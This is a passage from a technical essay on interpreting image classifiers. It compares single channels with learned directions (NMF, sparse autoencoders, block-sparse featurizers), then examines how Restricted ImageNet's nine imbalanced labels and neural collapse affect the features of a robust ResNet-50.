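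*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) suggests a more specific mechanism. Before the ReLU, three channels have eight possible combinations of positive and negative values. If all three are positive, the ReLU changes nothing, and if all three are negative, it sets them all to zero. In three of the remaining cases two channels stay active, and in the other three only one does, so that channel alone must encode whatever distinguished those images. A channel that is often active alone should therefore be easier to interpret. Klindt and colleagues found that the more closely a channel's activity followed the average of the whole layer, the less alike its top images looked. This correlation fits the mechanism but could have other causes.

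### Random directions and rotated channels

The first evidence was against treating single coordinates as special. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues took a layer's activation vector $\phi(x)$ and compared the images with the largest values of $\langle \phi(x), e_i\rangle$, where $e_i$ picks out one unit, with those with the largest values of $\langle \phi(x), v\rangle$, where $v$ is a random direction. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. For AlexNet, the top photographs looked equally coherent for units and random directions. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and that the natural basis is no better than a random one for inspecting it.

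They judged this by eye, from a few rows of images. Top images are also a weak test. If a late layer places similar images close together, the images furthest along almost any direction will come from some group of similar images, so the row will look coherent even if the direction has no meaning for the rest of the data.

Four years later, Bau and colleagues tested the claim on the 256 channels of the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They multiplied the activations by a random rotation $Q$ and used Network Dissection to count the distinct concepts that matched at least one channel. The count was 80 per cent lower after the rotation. They also applied partial rotations $Q^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha = 0$ changes nothing and $\alpha = 1$ is the full rotation, and the number of concepts fell as the rotation grew.

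The rotation loses no information. If the rest of the network computes $g(f(x))$ from the original activations $f(x)$, then $g'(r) = g(Q^{\top} r)$ computes the same result from the rotated activations $r$. In an extended account by much the same team, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also checked that later layers can be trained on rotated activations. They froze the convolutional layers of a scene classifier with 50.3 per cent accuracy and retrained the layers above. Accuracy rose to 51.9 per cent on the original activations and 51.7 per cent on rotated ones. They also applied ten more rotations to each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, which again lowered the number of concepts.

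One of their examples helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. A rotated channel that matched heads had very consistent top images, but over the whole dataset it outlined heads less well than the best original channel did.

The experiment compares the axes with random directions, each of which mixes nearly all 256 channels with a typical weight of about 0.06 each. The fall in the count shows that the axes are much better than a typical direction, but some carefully chosen directions could be better still. The method also counts distinct concepts, so part of the fall could come from several rotated channels matching the same concept.

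How far the result extends to ResNet-50 is also uncertain. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to AlexNet, interpretability dropped significantly. They suspect that batch normalisation lets the axes rotate more easily during training, and ResNet-50 uses it throughout. However, the deeper ResNet-152 matched more distinct concepts than the other four architectures they compared, though its last layer is also wide, and VGG did best relative to the number of channels.

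*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) later defended the use of single units on practical grounds. It argued that they show how a classifier breaks a scene class into visual concepts, and that current networks contain many interpretable ones. The approach still depends on training happening to produce such units.

### Three patterns in two coordinates

Single units are often *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated visual patterns. Nguyen and colleagues found one in a fully connected layer whose synthesised image was always the same hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, whatever image the optimisation started from, so the starting image did not cause the mixture.

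One explanation is that the layer spreads each pattern over several units. In support of this, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that researchers can often find a combination of units that encodes a single pattern. A stronger explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that the layer encodes more patterns than it has coordinates.

Suppose a layer has two coordinates and has to represent three patterns, with these directions:

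| Pattern | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 1 | 0 |
| Fur | 0 | 1 |
| Stripes | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Someone who inspects the coordinates will find photographs of wheels and of stripes for coordinate 1, and of fur and of stripes for coordinate 2. Both coordinates are polysemantic, even though each pattern has its own direction.

With this arrangement, different combinations of patterns can give the same vector. An image with stripes alone, at strength 1, gives (0.6, 0.8), but so does an image with wheels at strength 0.6 and fur at 0.8, because two numbers can't determine three strengths. If the columns of $D$ are the patterns' directions, $D^{\top}D$ is not invertible, which is how Elhage and colleagues formally define superposition. The ambiguity does little harm when patterns are *sparse*, meaning that each is absent from most images. Wheels and fur then rarely occur together,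 so the explanation that uses the fewest patterns is usually correct.

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect of sparsity with a small artificial network that had to store five features of decreasing importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones as perpendicular directions and left out the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers as about 0.31 along each of the two directions next to it.

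The pooled coordinates of ResNet-50 can't be negative, so two patterns can't have opposite directions, but many patterns can still have nearly perpendicular directions. If each pattern used 20 of the 2,048 coordinates, chosen at random and weighted equally, two patterns would share 0.2 coordinates on average, and the average cosine of the angle between them would be about 0.01.

According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the toy network shows that superposition definitely occurs in at least some situations, but Elhage and colleagues themselves say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. A polysemantic coordinate does not prove superposition either. If a layer stored exactly 2,048 patterns in perpendicular directions that did not line up with the axes, every coordinate would be a mixture, but there would be no more patterns than coordinates.

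### Non-negative matrix factorisation

If patterns lie along unknown directions, those directions have to be learned from the activations. *Dictionary learning* looks for a set of directions, the *dictionary*, such that each activation vector is approximately a combination of a few of them. For layers that follow a ReLU, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) is a simple way to do this.

1. Run $n$ images through the network and stack their activation vectors as the rows of a matrix $A$, with one column for each of the layer's $p$ coordinates.
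2. Choose the number of directions, $k$.
3. Start from a dictionary $D$ with $k$ columns and a matrix of strengths $Z$, both with no negative entries.
4. Hold $D$ fixed and find the best strengths, then hold $Z$ fixed and find the best directions. Repeat until the error stops falling.

The final matrices approximately solve

$$\min_{Z \ge 0,\; D \ge 0}\; \|A - Z D^{\top}\|_F,$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared errors. Suppose four images have the activations below.

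| Image | Activations | Strength of $d_1 = (2, 1, 0)$ | Strength of $d_2 = (0, 1, 3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (2, 2, 3) | 1 | 1 |

The middle coordinate is active in every image and would look polysemantic. Two directions, however, separate the patterns and reproduce all four vectors exactly. Neither matrix has negative entries, so the directions cannot cancel each other, which tends to leave many strengths at zero.

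### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders replace the search for each image's strengths with a small trained network. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe the common structure. With $R$ for an activation vector and $E$ for a matrix of encoder weights, the two steps are

$$z = g(E^{\top} R + b_e), \qquad \hat R = D z + b_d.$$

The encoder computes one number per dictionary direction, usually many more numbers than $R$ has coordinates. The function $g$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder then adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild the activation vector. Training adjusts both sets of weights and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ by gradient descent to minimise

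$$\|R - \hat R\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

summed over many images. The penalty on $z$ encourages the autoencoder to use few directions. Without a limit on the length of the directions, it could evade the penalty by making them longer and the strengths smaller, so the standard formulation caps their length at 1.

Sparse autoencoders differ mainly in their activation function $g$. The basic version uses ReLU. A *TopK* autoencoder keeps only the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. With $k = 2$, it turns (0.9, 0.1, −0.4, 0.6) into (0.9, 0, 0, 0.6). *JumpReLU* sets every value below a learned threshold to zero.

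With either kind of dictionary, the class scores remain easy to read. Leaving out the autoencoder's constant $b_d$, the score for class $c$ is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_l (w_c \cdot d_l)\, z_l + w_c \cdot (R - D z),$$

where $w_c$ lists the class's weights and $d_l$ is direction $l$. Each learned direction thus has a fixed weight for every class, as a coordinate does. The last term is the price: whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct still affects the score, and no direction accounts for it.

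### Neurons against learned directions

The test that matters for visualisation is whether people find learned directions easier to understand. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024; revised March 2026) compared them with single channels, called neurons in the paper, in an ordinary ResNet-50 and in VGG16. The study recruited 481 participants and reports 16,835 responses. After checks on attention and completion time, 392 participants remained in the analysis, split across three experiments (133, 130 and 129). The response total is exactly 35 per person recruited, so it probably includes responses from participants excluded from the analysis.

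They used 80 neurons from each network, spread over 43 layers of ResNet-50 and 11 layers of VGG16. The ResNet-50 neurons were the ones that Zimmermann and colleagues had tested in 2023, read one step later so that a ReLU made them non-negative. For each neuron they then derived one matching direction:

1. They took the 300 images that activated the neuron most strongly.
2. On those images, they used NMF to learn ten directions from the activations of the neuron's whole layer.
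3. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten across the 300 images.
4. They ranked 2,900 images by that direction. These were the 2,500 that activated the neuron most and the 400 that activated it least.

Colin and colleagues preferred NMF to sparse autoencoders because its directions can't have negative entries, whereas an autoencoder may learn directions in which no activation vector can point. They also consider NMF more stable. A direction chosen at random from the ten might have been noise, and choosing the one most important to the predictions would have favoured the dictionary, because the neurons weren't chosen for importance.

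Each participant saw either neurons or learned directions, and chose between two query images in the forced-choice task of Borowski and colleagues. The first experiment used the task nearly unchanged. In the other two, the researchers tried to stop people from answering just by recognising the kind of object. If the strongly activating references showed monkeys, for example, they also looked for monkeys among the 400 weakly activating images, and used a broader category where necessary. They found matches for all but one of the ResNet-50 units and dropped that one.

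| Experiment | Neurons | Learned directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% ± 1.5 | 83.5% ± 1.4 | 4.7 points |
| II: ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% ± 1.6 | 85.1% ± 1.4 | 8.9 points |
| III: VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% ± 1.6 | 81.5% ± 1.5 | 4.4 points |

The margins are 95 per cent confidence intervals, and all three differences are statistically significant. In the second experiment, learned directions reduced the number of wrong answers by more than a third. The gap for ResNet-50 nearly doubled when the categories matched, so recognising the kind of object had probably hidden part of the neurons' disadvantage. The learned directions also mattered to the networks' decisions about as much as the neurons did. A measure based on gradient times activation showed no significant difference in ResNet-50 and a small difference in favour of the directions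 in VGG16.

### Depth and axis alignment

Learned directions became easier to interpret in deeper layers, with a correlation between accuracy and depth of 0.35 in ResNet-50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, neither significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues infer that dictionaries help more in deeper layers, which would make them most useful near the pooled layer. This is plausible but uncertain, because a significant correlation and a non-significant one may not differ reliably from each other. In a rough calculation that treats the two conditions as independent, the correlations do not differ significantly in either network. The experiment also covered only 80 units over 43 layers, so few of them were near the end of ResNet-50.

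To measure how far the learned directions differ from single neurons, they used a sparsity index. For a direction $d$ in a layer with $p$ neurons, it is

$$H(d) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \|d\|_1 / \|d\|_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1},$$

where $\|d\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights and $\|d\|_2$ is the direction's length. With four neurons, the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16, a small but highly significant difference. Both values are far from a single neuron. In a layer with 2,048 coordinates, a direction with equal weights on about 760 of them and none on the others would score 0.40.

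Colin and colleagues take the lower score as a sign that ResNet-50 has more superposition. The index is indirect evidence, since it measures how many neurons a direction involves, not how many patterns the layer encodes. A layer without superposition could score just as low if its patterns weren't aligned with the axes. A dictionary of ten directions can't show by itself that a wide layer encodes more patterns than it has coordinates.

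Whether or not that interpretation is right, the choice between neurons and learned directions affects which network looks more interpretable. With neurons, ResNet-50 and VGG16 were nearly tied at 76.2 and 77.1 per cent. The automated measure that Zimmermann and colleagues introduced in 2024, which also scored neurons, had put VGG16 slightly ahead. With learned directions, ResNet-50 led by 85.1 to 81.5 per cent. The evidence for that lead is moderate. The published p-value of 0.016 is for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03.

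### How much the comparison shows

Step 3 of the matching procedure makes the task easier for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the basis. If a neuron responds to wheels and to stripes, its references show both, while the matched direction may show only wheels. People find wheels alone easier to recognise than the mixture, but the direction describes only part of what the neuron does, and a full account would also need the stripes direction. Someone who replaces coordinates with learned directions will therefore often have more units to inspect.

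The experiments, like the original forced-choice test, don't show whether people can predict a direction's moderate values. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that matching categories only partly prevented people from answering by kind of object. They tested two networks, both trained in the ordinary way. They haven't yet tested dictionaries learned from a layer's activations on all images, the kind most researchers use.

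Klindt and colleagues grouped the activation vectors of an early ResNet-50 layer into clusters, used the cluster centres as directions and scored each direction by how similar its top five images were. They measured similarity with another network, whose choices agreed moderately well with people's for early layers. The cluster directions scored higher than the 256 channels, even in a network with random weights. Part of the advantage must therefore come from the images and the architecture, since an untrained network has learned no patterns to store in superposition. Training did change what the directions captured. Colour best predicted their responses in the untrained network, while image class became a better predictor in the trained one. Colin and colleagues did not test an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of their 4 to 9 points would remain in one.

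### Data, dictionary size and random seed

A coordinate is part of the network, so anyone who downloads the same weights gets the same coordinate 1456. A learned direction also depends on the images used, the number of directions and the training procedure. For each neuron, Colin and colleagues learned a new dictionary from 300 images, and another set of images would have given somewhat different directions.

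Even with fixed data, non-negative factorisation may not give a unique set of directions. The vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) can be factorised exactly using either themselves or the plain coordinates (1, 0) and (0, 1) as directions, so reconstruction error can't distinguish the two sets. Sparsity favours the first set, which needs one direction per image instead of two, but preferring sparsity is an assumption about images, not something found in the data.

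A dictionary with too few directions has to merge patterns, while one with too many can split a single pattern into special cases, so that "dog" becomes several directions for breeds or poses. Colin and colleagues chose ten directions, hoping this would exceed the number of patterns in any one neuron and that the spare directions would absorb noise.

With sparse autoencoders, the directions found also depend on the random seed, because training starts from random weights and can end in different local minima. Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier reports of this instability, but their own experiments concern the choice of autoencoder. A ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder can isolate a pattern only if a flat boundary separates it from everything else. Using a TopK autoencoder means assuming that patterns differ in angle and that each needs the same number of directions.

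Hindupur and colleagues first tested this on artificial clusters in a plane. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders reached a perfect F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but never exceeded 0.5 for a cluster that no straight line could separate. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected. In a second test, five clusters had between 6 and 126 internal dimensions, and TopK reconstructed a cluster well only when $k$ was larger than that cluster's dimension. They designed a new autoencoder around these problems, and it also separated ten ImageNet classes best in the activations of DINOv2. The artificial data suited their design, but the other autoencoders' failures don't depend on that design, and they show that a dictionary lacking a direction for some pattern is poor evidence that the network lacks the pattern.

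A researcher can reduce these problems by training several dictionaries with different seeds and image samples, and keeping only the directions that recur almost unchanged. Publishing the dictionary lets others inspect the same directions. Even with both steps, the choice of method still affects which directions are found.

### Patterns that need several dimensions

Some patterns may not fit any single direction. For example, a curve can have any orientation. If a layer represents a curve at angle $\theta$ by the pair $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, a direction pointing at angle $\theta_0$ responds with $\cos(\theta - \theta_0)$ and looks like a detector for curves at $\theta_0$. A dozen such directions will look like a dozen separate features, although the layer stores one pattern that varies in two dimensions.

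Block-sparse featurizers, introduced in 2026 by researchers at the company Goodfire, are designed to find whole subspaces. Fel, Kowal and Byun explain in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that the encoder's outputs form blocks, each of which spans a small subspace. The simplest version keeps only the few blocks whose outputs have the greatest length, and allows any combination of values within those blocks. An ordinary sparse autoencoder instead applies its sparsity constraint to each direction separately.

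Researchers had long known that early layers of Inception V1 contain individual curve detectors, each tuned to one orientation. Fel and colleagues found a single block that follows a curve smoothly through a full rotation. Part of the block repeats every 180 degrees instead of 360, which would explain why some known curve neurons do the same. In the vision transformer DINOv3, one block covers the parts of an arch from bottom to top. Each block had 16 dimensions available but rarely used more than about four, and the average over 32,000 blocks was between two and four.

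Fel and colleagues conclude that most concepts in vision models are multidimensional, but they don't claim a final answer. Their method may overstate the number of dimensions. It penalises the number of blocks used rather than the number of directions, so it can reduce the penalty by putting two unrelated patterns that often occur together, such as a dog and a leash, into one block. Smooth variation within a block, as with the curves, is better evidence of a single pattern than the number of dimensions alone. The published examples come from early convolutional layers, transformers and image generators. None come from a pooled layer, where averaging over positions could blur some of this variation.

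Maximising the length of a block's output gives only one example from a range, so a researcher would have to choose several points within the block, make an image for each and look at how the images change from one to the next.

### Where a single coordinate is still defensible

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* questions the use of directions in general. Multiplying a layer's activations by a constant can switch later units on or off, so direction alone doesn't determine what the network does. This objection is much weaker in the pooled layer because no ReLU follows it, and doubling the pooled vector doubles each score apart from its constant term. Coordinates and learned directions are therefore both legitimate units there, and the choice depends on the purpose.

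A coordinate is the better choice when other people have to reproduce the analysis exactly, or when the results build on existing annotations such as those of Salient ImageNet. Coordinates are also adequate for finding errors. For example, Barlow's split on coordinate 1456 is useful even if the coordinate responds to something besides buckles, as long as the coordinate's description is correct for purses. Coordinates are also the natural units for explaining a sparse classifier that is already in use.

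Coordinates are also defensible when they are clear individually. Klindt and colleagues added pairs of neurons together and measured whether the sum was easier to interpret than the better of the two. Most sums were harder to interpret, and the neurons that were clearest on their own had the least to gain from pairing. A researcher can apply a similar check to a coordinate by learning a small dictionary from its top images. If one direction dominates and lies close to the coordinate's axis, the dictionary adds little. If two strong directions appear, such as one for wheels and one for stripes, the coordinate needs two descriptions.

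Robust networks may be another favourable case, because their coordinates already give recognisable pictures without a dictionary. Elhage and colleagues found preliminary evidence in toy networks linking superposition to adversarial examples, which would fit with robust networks having less superposition. Neither observation rules out mixtures in robust coordinates, and some of Barlow's users reported them.

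Single coordinates are hardest to justify when studying the deep layers of ordinary networks, making claims about everything a layer encodes, or comparing architectures. A researcher who compares two networks using only coordinates may mistake a difference in how they arrange their patterns for a difference in what they have learned.

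## Training on a restricted set of images

The features that can be found in a pooled layer, along its axes or between them, also depend on the training images and labels. Most of the pictures Engstrom and colleagues published come from networks trained on Restricted ImageNet, which keeps about a fifth of ImageNet's classes and merges them into nine kinds of animal. Their figures for full ImageNet are in an appendix.

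### Nine labels for 203 classes

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) introduced Restricted ImageNet. ImageNet's classes are numbered from 0 to 999, and each of the nine classes in Restricted ImageNet combines a range of consecutive ImageNet classes. The counts below are calculated from the published ranges.

| Label | ImageNet classes | Number of classes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 151–268 | 118 | 58.1% |
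| Bird | 80–100 | 21 | 10.3% |
| Insect | 300–319 | 20 | 9.9% |
| Primate | 365–382 | 18 | 8.9% |
| Fish | 389–397 | 9 | 4.4% |
| Cat | 281–285 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Turtle | 33–37 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Crab | 118–121 | 4 | 2.0% |
| Frog | 30–32 | 3 | 1.5% |

Some labels are narrower than they sound. "Fish" leaves out the tench, the goldfish and the great white shark, which are classes 0 to 2 in Hugging Face's *imagenet 1k*. "Bird" covers 21 of the 59 bird classes that *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) counts in ImageNet.

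Dogs probably also make up about 58 per cent of the training images. Neither the original paper nor the documentation of robustness, the software library that Engstrom and colleagues used, mentions balancing this dataset. The library's guide to *Creating a custom dataset by superclassing ImageNet* offers balanced versions of other merged datasets, with every class cut to the size of the smallest. Without balancing, the number of images in a merged class closely follows the number of original classes it contains. In the similar dataset of *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022), the largest label covers 116 of 253 classes (46 per cent) and 145,273 of 311,279 training images (47 per cent). Dogs are over-represented even in full ImageNet, where *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) criticises their share of more than 10 per cent.

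Balancing the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet would discard most of its images. The smallest class, frog, combines three ImageNet classes and has about 3,900 training images, so nine classes of that size would keep about 35,000 of roughly 260,000 images. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) describes a compromise that uses only the five largest classes, with 10,000 images each.

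Engstrom and colleagues restricted the images for practical reasons. They write that robust networks for full ImageNet are difficult to get because the task is hard and needs a lot of computation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives the same two reasons for using the same dataset. Engstrom and colleagues' attack takes seven steps for each training image, and each step needs a forward and a backward pass. Updating the weights needs one more pair, so robust training takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. They trained for 110 passes through the data, and using a fifth of the images cut the computation for each of these to a fifth.

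### Accuracy on the two datasets

The attacks in this table could change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 3, as in training.

| Network | Restricted, unaltered | Restricted, attacked | Full, unaltered | Full, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 98.01% | 4.74% | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 92.39% | 81.91% | 57.90% | 35.16% |

Robust training lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 5.6 points on the restricted set of nine classes and by 18.2 points on full ImageNet, which has a thousand. Errors rise proportionally more on the restricted set, however, where they nearly quadruple (from 2.0 to 7.6 per cent), than on full ImageNet, where they less than double. Under attack, the robust network keeps 89 per cent of its correct answers on the restricted set and 61 per cent on full ImageNet.

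Much of the difference in accuracy must come from the restricted task being easier. Confusing two breeds of dog is an error on full ImageNet but not on the restricted set. If the test images have the same proportions as the classes, a program that labelled every image "dog" would score 58.1 per cent, slightly more than the robust network scores on full ImageNet.

Both networks can be compared on the same nine classes. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) tests robust classifiers from other groups on Restricted ImageNet by averaging the logits of the original classes behind each label. Doing this for the full-ImageNet network of Engstrom and colleagues would show how much of the 34-point gap disappears. They don't report this figure.

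The overall score also gives little information about the small classes. Frogs, turtles and crabs account for 12 of the 203 classes, or 5.9 per cent. The robust network could misclassify every image in them and still score 92.39 per cent. This is unlikely, but the score alone is no evidence that the network has learned good features for frogs.

### Three changes at once

The restricted set has fewer kinds of image than full ImageNet, coarser labels and very unequal class frequencies. Each of these differences could affect the trained network's pooled coordinates in a different way.

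The restricted set leaves out 797 classes, including the purses, monasteries and baseballs in Barlow's examples. Detecting buckles or stitching then doesn't reduce the training loss unless it helps to classify animals. The network may still learn other inanimate patterns, because photographs of animals also contain water, grass, sofas and leashes. The layer still has 2,048 coordinates, so more are available for each remaining pattern. This reduces the need for superposition, which alone might make the coordinates of a restricted network clearer. But the number of images also falls, from 1.28 million to about 260,000, which would probably make the features worse.

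Merging the dog labels removes the penalty for confusing breeds. A network with 118 separate dog labels has to encode whatever distinguishes a husky from a malamute, whereas a snout detector may be enough for a network with a single dog label. That network could still learn the differences between breeds, and it may need several detectors anyway because dogs look so different from one another. The effect of merging could therefore depend on how varied each label's images are.

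The third change follows from the second, since the 203 original classes were nearly equal in size before merging. In a random batch of 256 images, about 149 would now be dogs and four would be frogs. For an image that gives no useful evidence, the network has the lowest expected loss if its probabilities equal the class frequencies, which puts the dog logit above the frog logit by

$$\ln\frac{118}{3} \approx 3.7.$$

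The constants $b_c$ can produce this difference without any change to the features. But the features may change too, because a given improvement on every dog image lowers the average loss 39 times as much as the same improvement on every frog image. Training may therefore devote more coordinates to distinguishing dogs from everything else.

### What nine logits can read

After merging, the last layer still computes the class scores as $S(x) = W R(x) + b$, but $W$ now has nine rows and 2,048 columns. Its rank is at most nine, so there are at least 2,039 independent directions $u$ with $Wu = 0$. Moving the pooled vector along any of them leaves every logit unchanged.

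The probabilities depend on even less, because the softmax uses only differences between logits. There are 36 pairs of classes, but every difference $w_c - w_d$ is a combination of just eight:

$$w_1 - w_9,\; w_2 - w_9,\; \ldots,\; w_8 - w_9.$$

The probabilities depend on at most eight independent directions of the pooled layer. For full ImageNet, the limits are 999 for the probabilities and 1,000 for the logits.

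A smaller case with three coordinates and two classes, whose weights are $w_1 = (1, 0, 2)$ and $w_2 = (0, 1, 2)$, shows both limits. The pooled vector (3, 1, 1) gives logits of 5 and 3. Adding (2, 2, −1) changes the vector to (5, 3, 0) but leaves the logits at 5 and 3. Adding (0, 0, 1) to the original vector raises the logits to 7 and 5, but their difference is still 2, so the probabilities stay the same. Only movement along $w_1 - w_2 = (1, -1, 0)$ affects the probabilities.

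The same limit applies to the signal that trains the network. Let $p_c$ be the probability the network gives class $c$, and let $y_c$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The derivative of the usual loss with respect to the pooled vector is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial R} = \sum_{c=1}^{9} (p_c - y_c)\,w_c = \sum_{c=1}^{8} (p_c - y_c)(w_c - w_9).$$

The second form follows because the probabilities and the $y_c$ each sum to 1, so their differences sum to zero. At any point in training, the derivative with respect to the pooled vector lies in the same eight-dimensional space for every training image. The adversarial attack also backpropagates this derivative to the pixels, so robust training directly resists only changes to $R$ within that space. The space can rotate during training as the weights change.

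More than eight coordinates can matter, and the layer can contain more than eight patterns. Each of the 2,048 coordinates can have a different weight for each of the nine classes. Suppose one coordinate responds to pointed ears and another to floppy ears, and both have a weight of 1 for "dog" and 0 for everything else. The class scores depend only on the sum of these two coordinates, so they don't distinguish between the two kinds of ear. But the network needs both detectors to recognise both kinds of dog. The convolutional layers before the pooling are non-linear, and many different patterns can contribute to one score.

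The algebra does limit how well single coordinates line up with what the classifier reads. Let $P$ be the projection onto the space spanned by the weight differences, and let $e_k$ be the axis of coordinate $k$. Adding up the squared lengths of the projected axes gives the dimension of that space:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{2048} \|P e_k\|^2 = \operatorname{trace}(P) \le 8.$$

In the nine-class network, on average at most 8/2,048, or 0.4 per cent, of a coordinate axis's squared length lies in the space that determines the probabilities, so a typical axis is at about 86 degrees or more to that space. For full ImageNet, the limit is 999/2,048, or 49 per cent. A coordinate in the nine-class network can still have a strong effect if its weights are large, but most of what distinguishes one coordinate from another has no effect on the nine probabilities.

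### Neural collapse

If training rewards only eight directions, variation in the others might disappear. Something like this does happen in classifiers trained for a very long time. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) named the phenomenon *neural collapse*. It has four parts, which develop after the network has reached zero error on its training images:

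1. The pooled vectors of all training images in a class converge to the class mean.
2. Measured from the overall mean, the class means become equally long and equally far apart in angle.
3. Each class's weight vector comes to point in the same direction as its class mean.
4. The network's answer becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

The arrangement in the second part is a *simplex*. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) explains that its corners lie on a sphere, as far from one another as possible. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two centred class means is $-1/(C-1)$. The angle is about 97 degrees for nine classes, where the cosine is −1/8, and very close to 90 degrees for 1,000 classes. Nine such means span exactly eight dimensions, the same number in which the nine class probabilities can vary.

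Complete collapse would be bad for feature visualisation. Each coordinate would have only nine values across the training set, one for each label. A poodle on a sofa and a husky in snow would give the same value, and the order of the top photographs within a class would be arbitrary. A coordinate could still be high for dogs and crabs and low for birds, but nobody could learn from the training images which part of a dog had raised it.

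*On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether collapse also happens under robust training. The experiments used a VGG network and a ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 passes through the data. In ordinary networks, the training images collapsed. A small attack could still move an image's vector from its own class mean to the neighbourhood of another. The original paper on neural collapse had reported that robustness improves as collapse progresses, but evidently it doesn't improve enough to stop a standard attack.

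Su and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks collapsed on both the unaltered and the attacked training images. The two sets of class means formed the same simplex, although the attacked images were more spread out around them. TRADES, another robust training method, penalises differences between the network's outputs for an image and its altered version. Networks trained this way had about ten times as much spread within classes and formed no simplex, so a network can be robust without collapsing.

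Engstrom and colleagues used adversarial training, the method that leads to collapse, but complete collapse is unlikely in their restricted network. Su and colleagues trained until their networks classified every attacked training image correctly, whereas Engstrom and colleagues stopped after 110 passes and report only test accuracy, which was 81.91 per cent under attack. The simplex also presupposes classes of equal size, and 58 per cent of the restricted images are dogs, so the class means would probably form some other shape.

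Collapse is also much weaker on images outside the training set. Earlier work had shown this for ordinary networks, and Su and colleagues found that robust training made the difference larger. Searching test photographs for strong activations should therefore reveal more variation within a class than searching training photographs. Collapse builds up gradually from the early layers to the last one, and more slowly in robust networks, so coarse labels should do the most damage in the pooled layer.

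### Fewer classes and coarser labels in AlexNet

The most systematic evidence on these changes comes from ordinary networks. Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, trained AlexNet on many versions of ImageNet and then trained each network further on other tasks. These included detecting objects from 20 classes in the PASCAL photographs, scored by mean average precision out of 100, and sorting the SUN photographs into 397 kinds of scene, scored by accuracy.

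| First training | PASCAL objects | SUN scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All images, 1,000 labels | 58.3 | 52.2 |
| All images, 127 merged labels | 55.5 | 48.7 |
| 500 classes, 1,000 images each | 57.1 | 50.6 |
| 1,000 classes, 500 images each | 57.0 | 49.7 |
| 250 classes, 1,000 images each | 54.8 | 45.7 |
| 1,000 classes, 250 images each | 52.5 | 46.7 |
| None (random starting weights) | 41.3 | 35.7 |

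The second row isolates the effect of merging labels, because the images stay the same. Training with 127 labels kept 84 per cent of full ImageNet's benefit over random starting weights on PASCAL and 79 per cent on SUN. Merging to 486 labels lowered scores by only 1.7 points on PASCAL and 0.8 on SUN, and slightly improved results on a third task, recognising human actions.

Huh and colleagues also tested whether the network trained on 127 labels could separate the original classes that it had not been trained to tell apart. They classified each image by its nearest neighbours in one of the last layers. Accuracy was only about 15 per cent lower than for a network trained on the original labels. Merging the labels therefore does not erase the differences between monkeys, and a network can learn many of them from a single label that covers all monkeys.

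But 127 labels are many more than Restricted ImageNet's nine. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* used 11, one of which covered all 118 dog classes. Features learned from these labels alone separated the 1,000 original classes less well than features learned without labels, by treating every image as its own class. Combining the two kinds of training raised the share of images whose nearest neighbour had the right original class from 42.8 to 51.4 per cent. Merging classes into very few labels does seem to lose a lot of detail. Restricted ImageNet is closer to this case, though its images are less varied.

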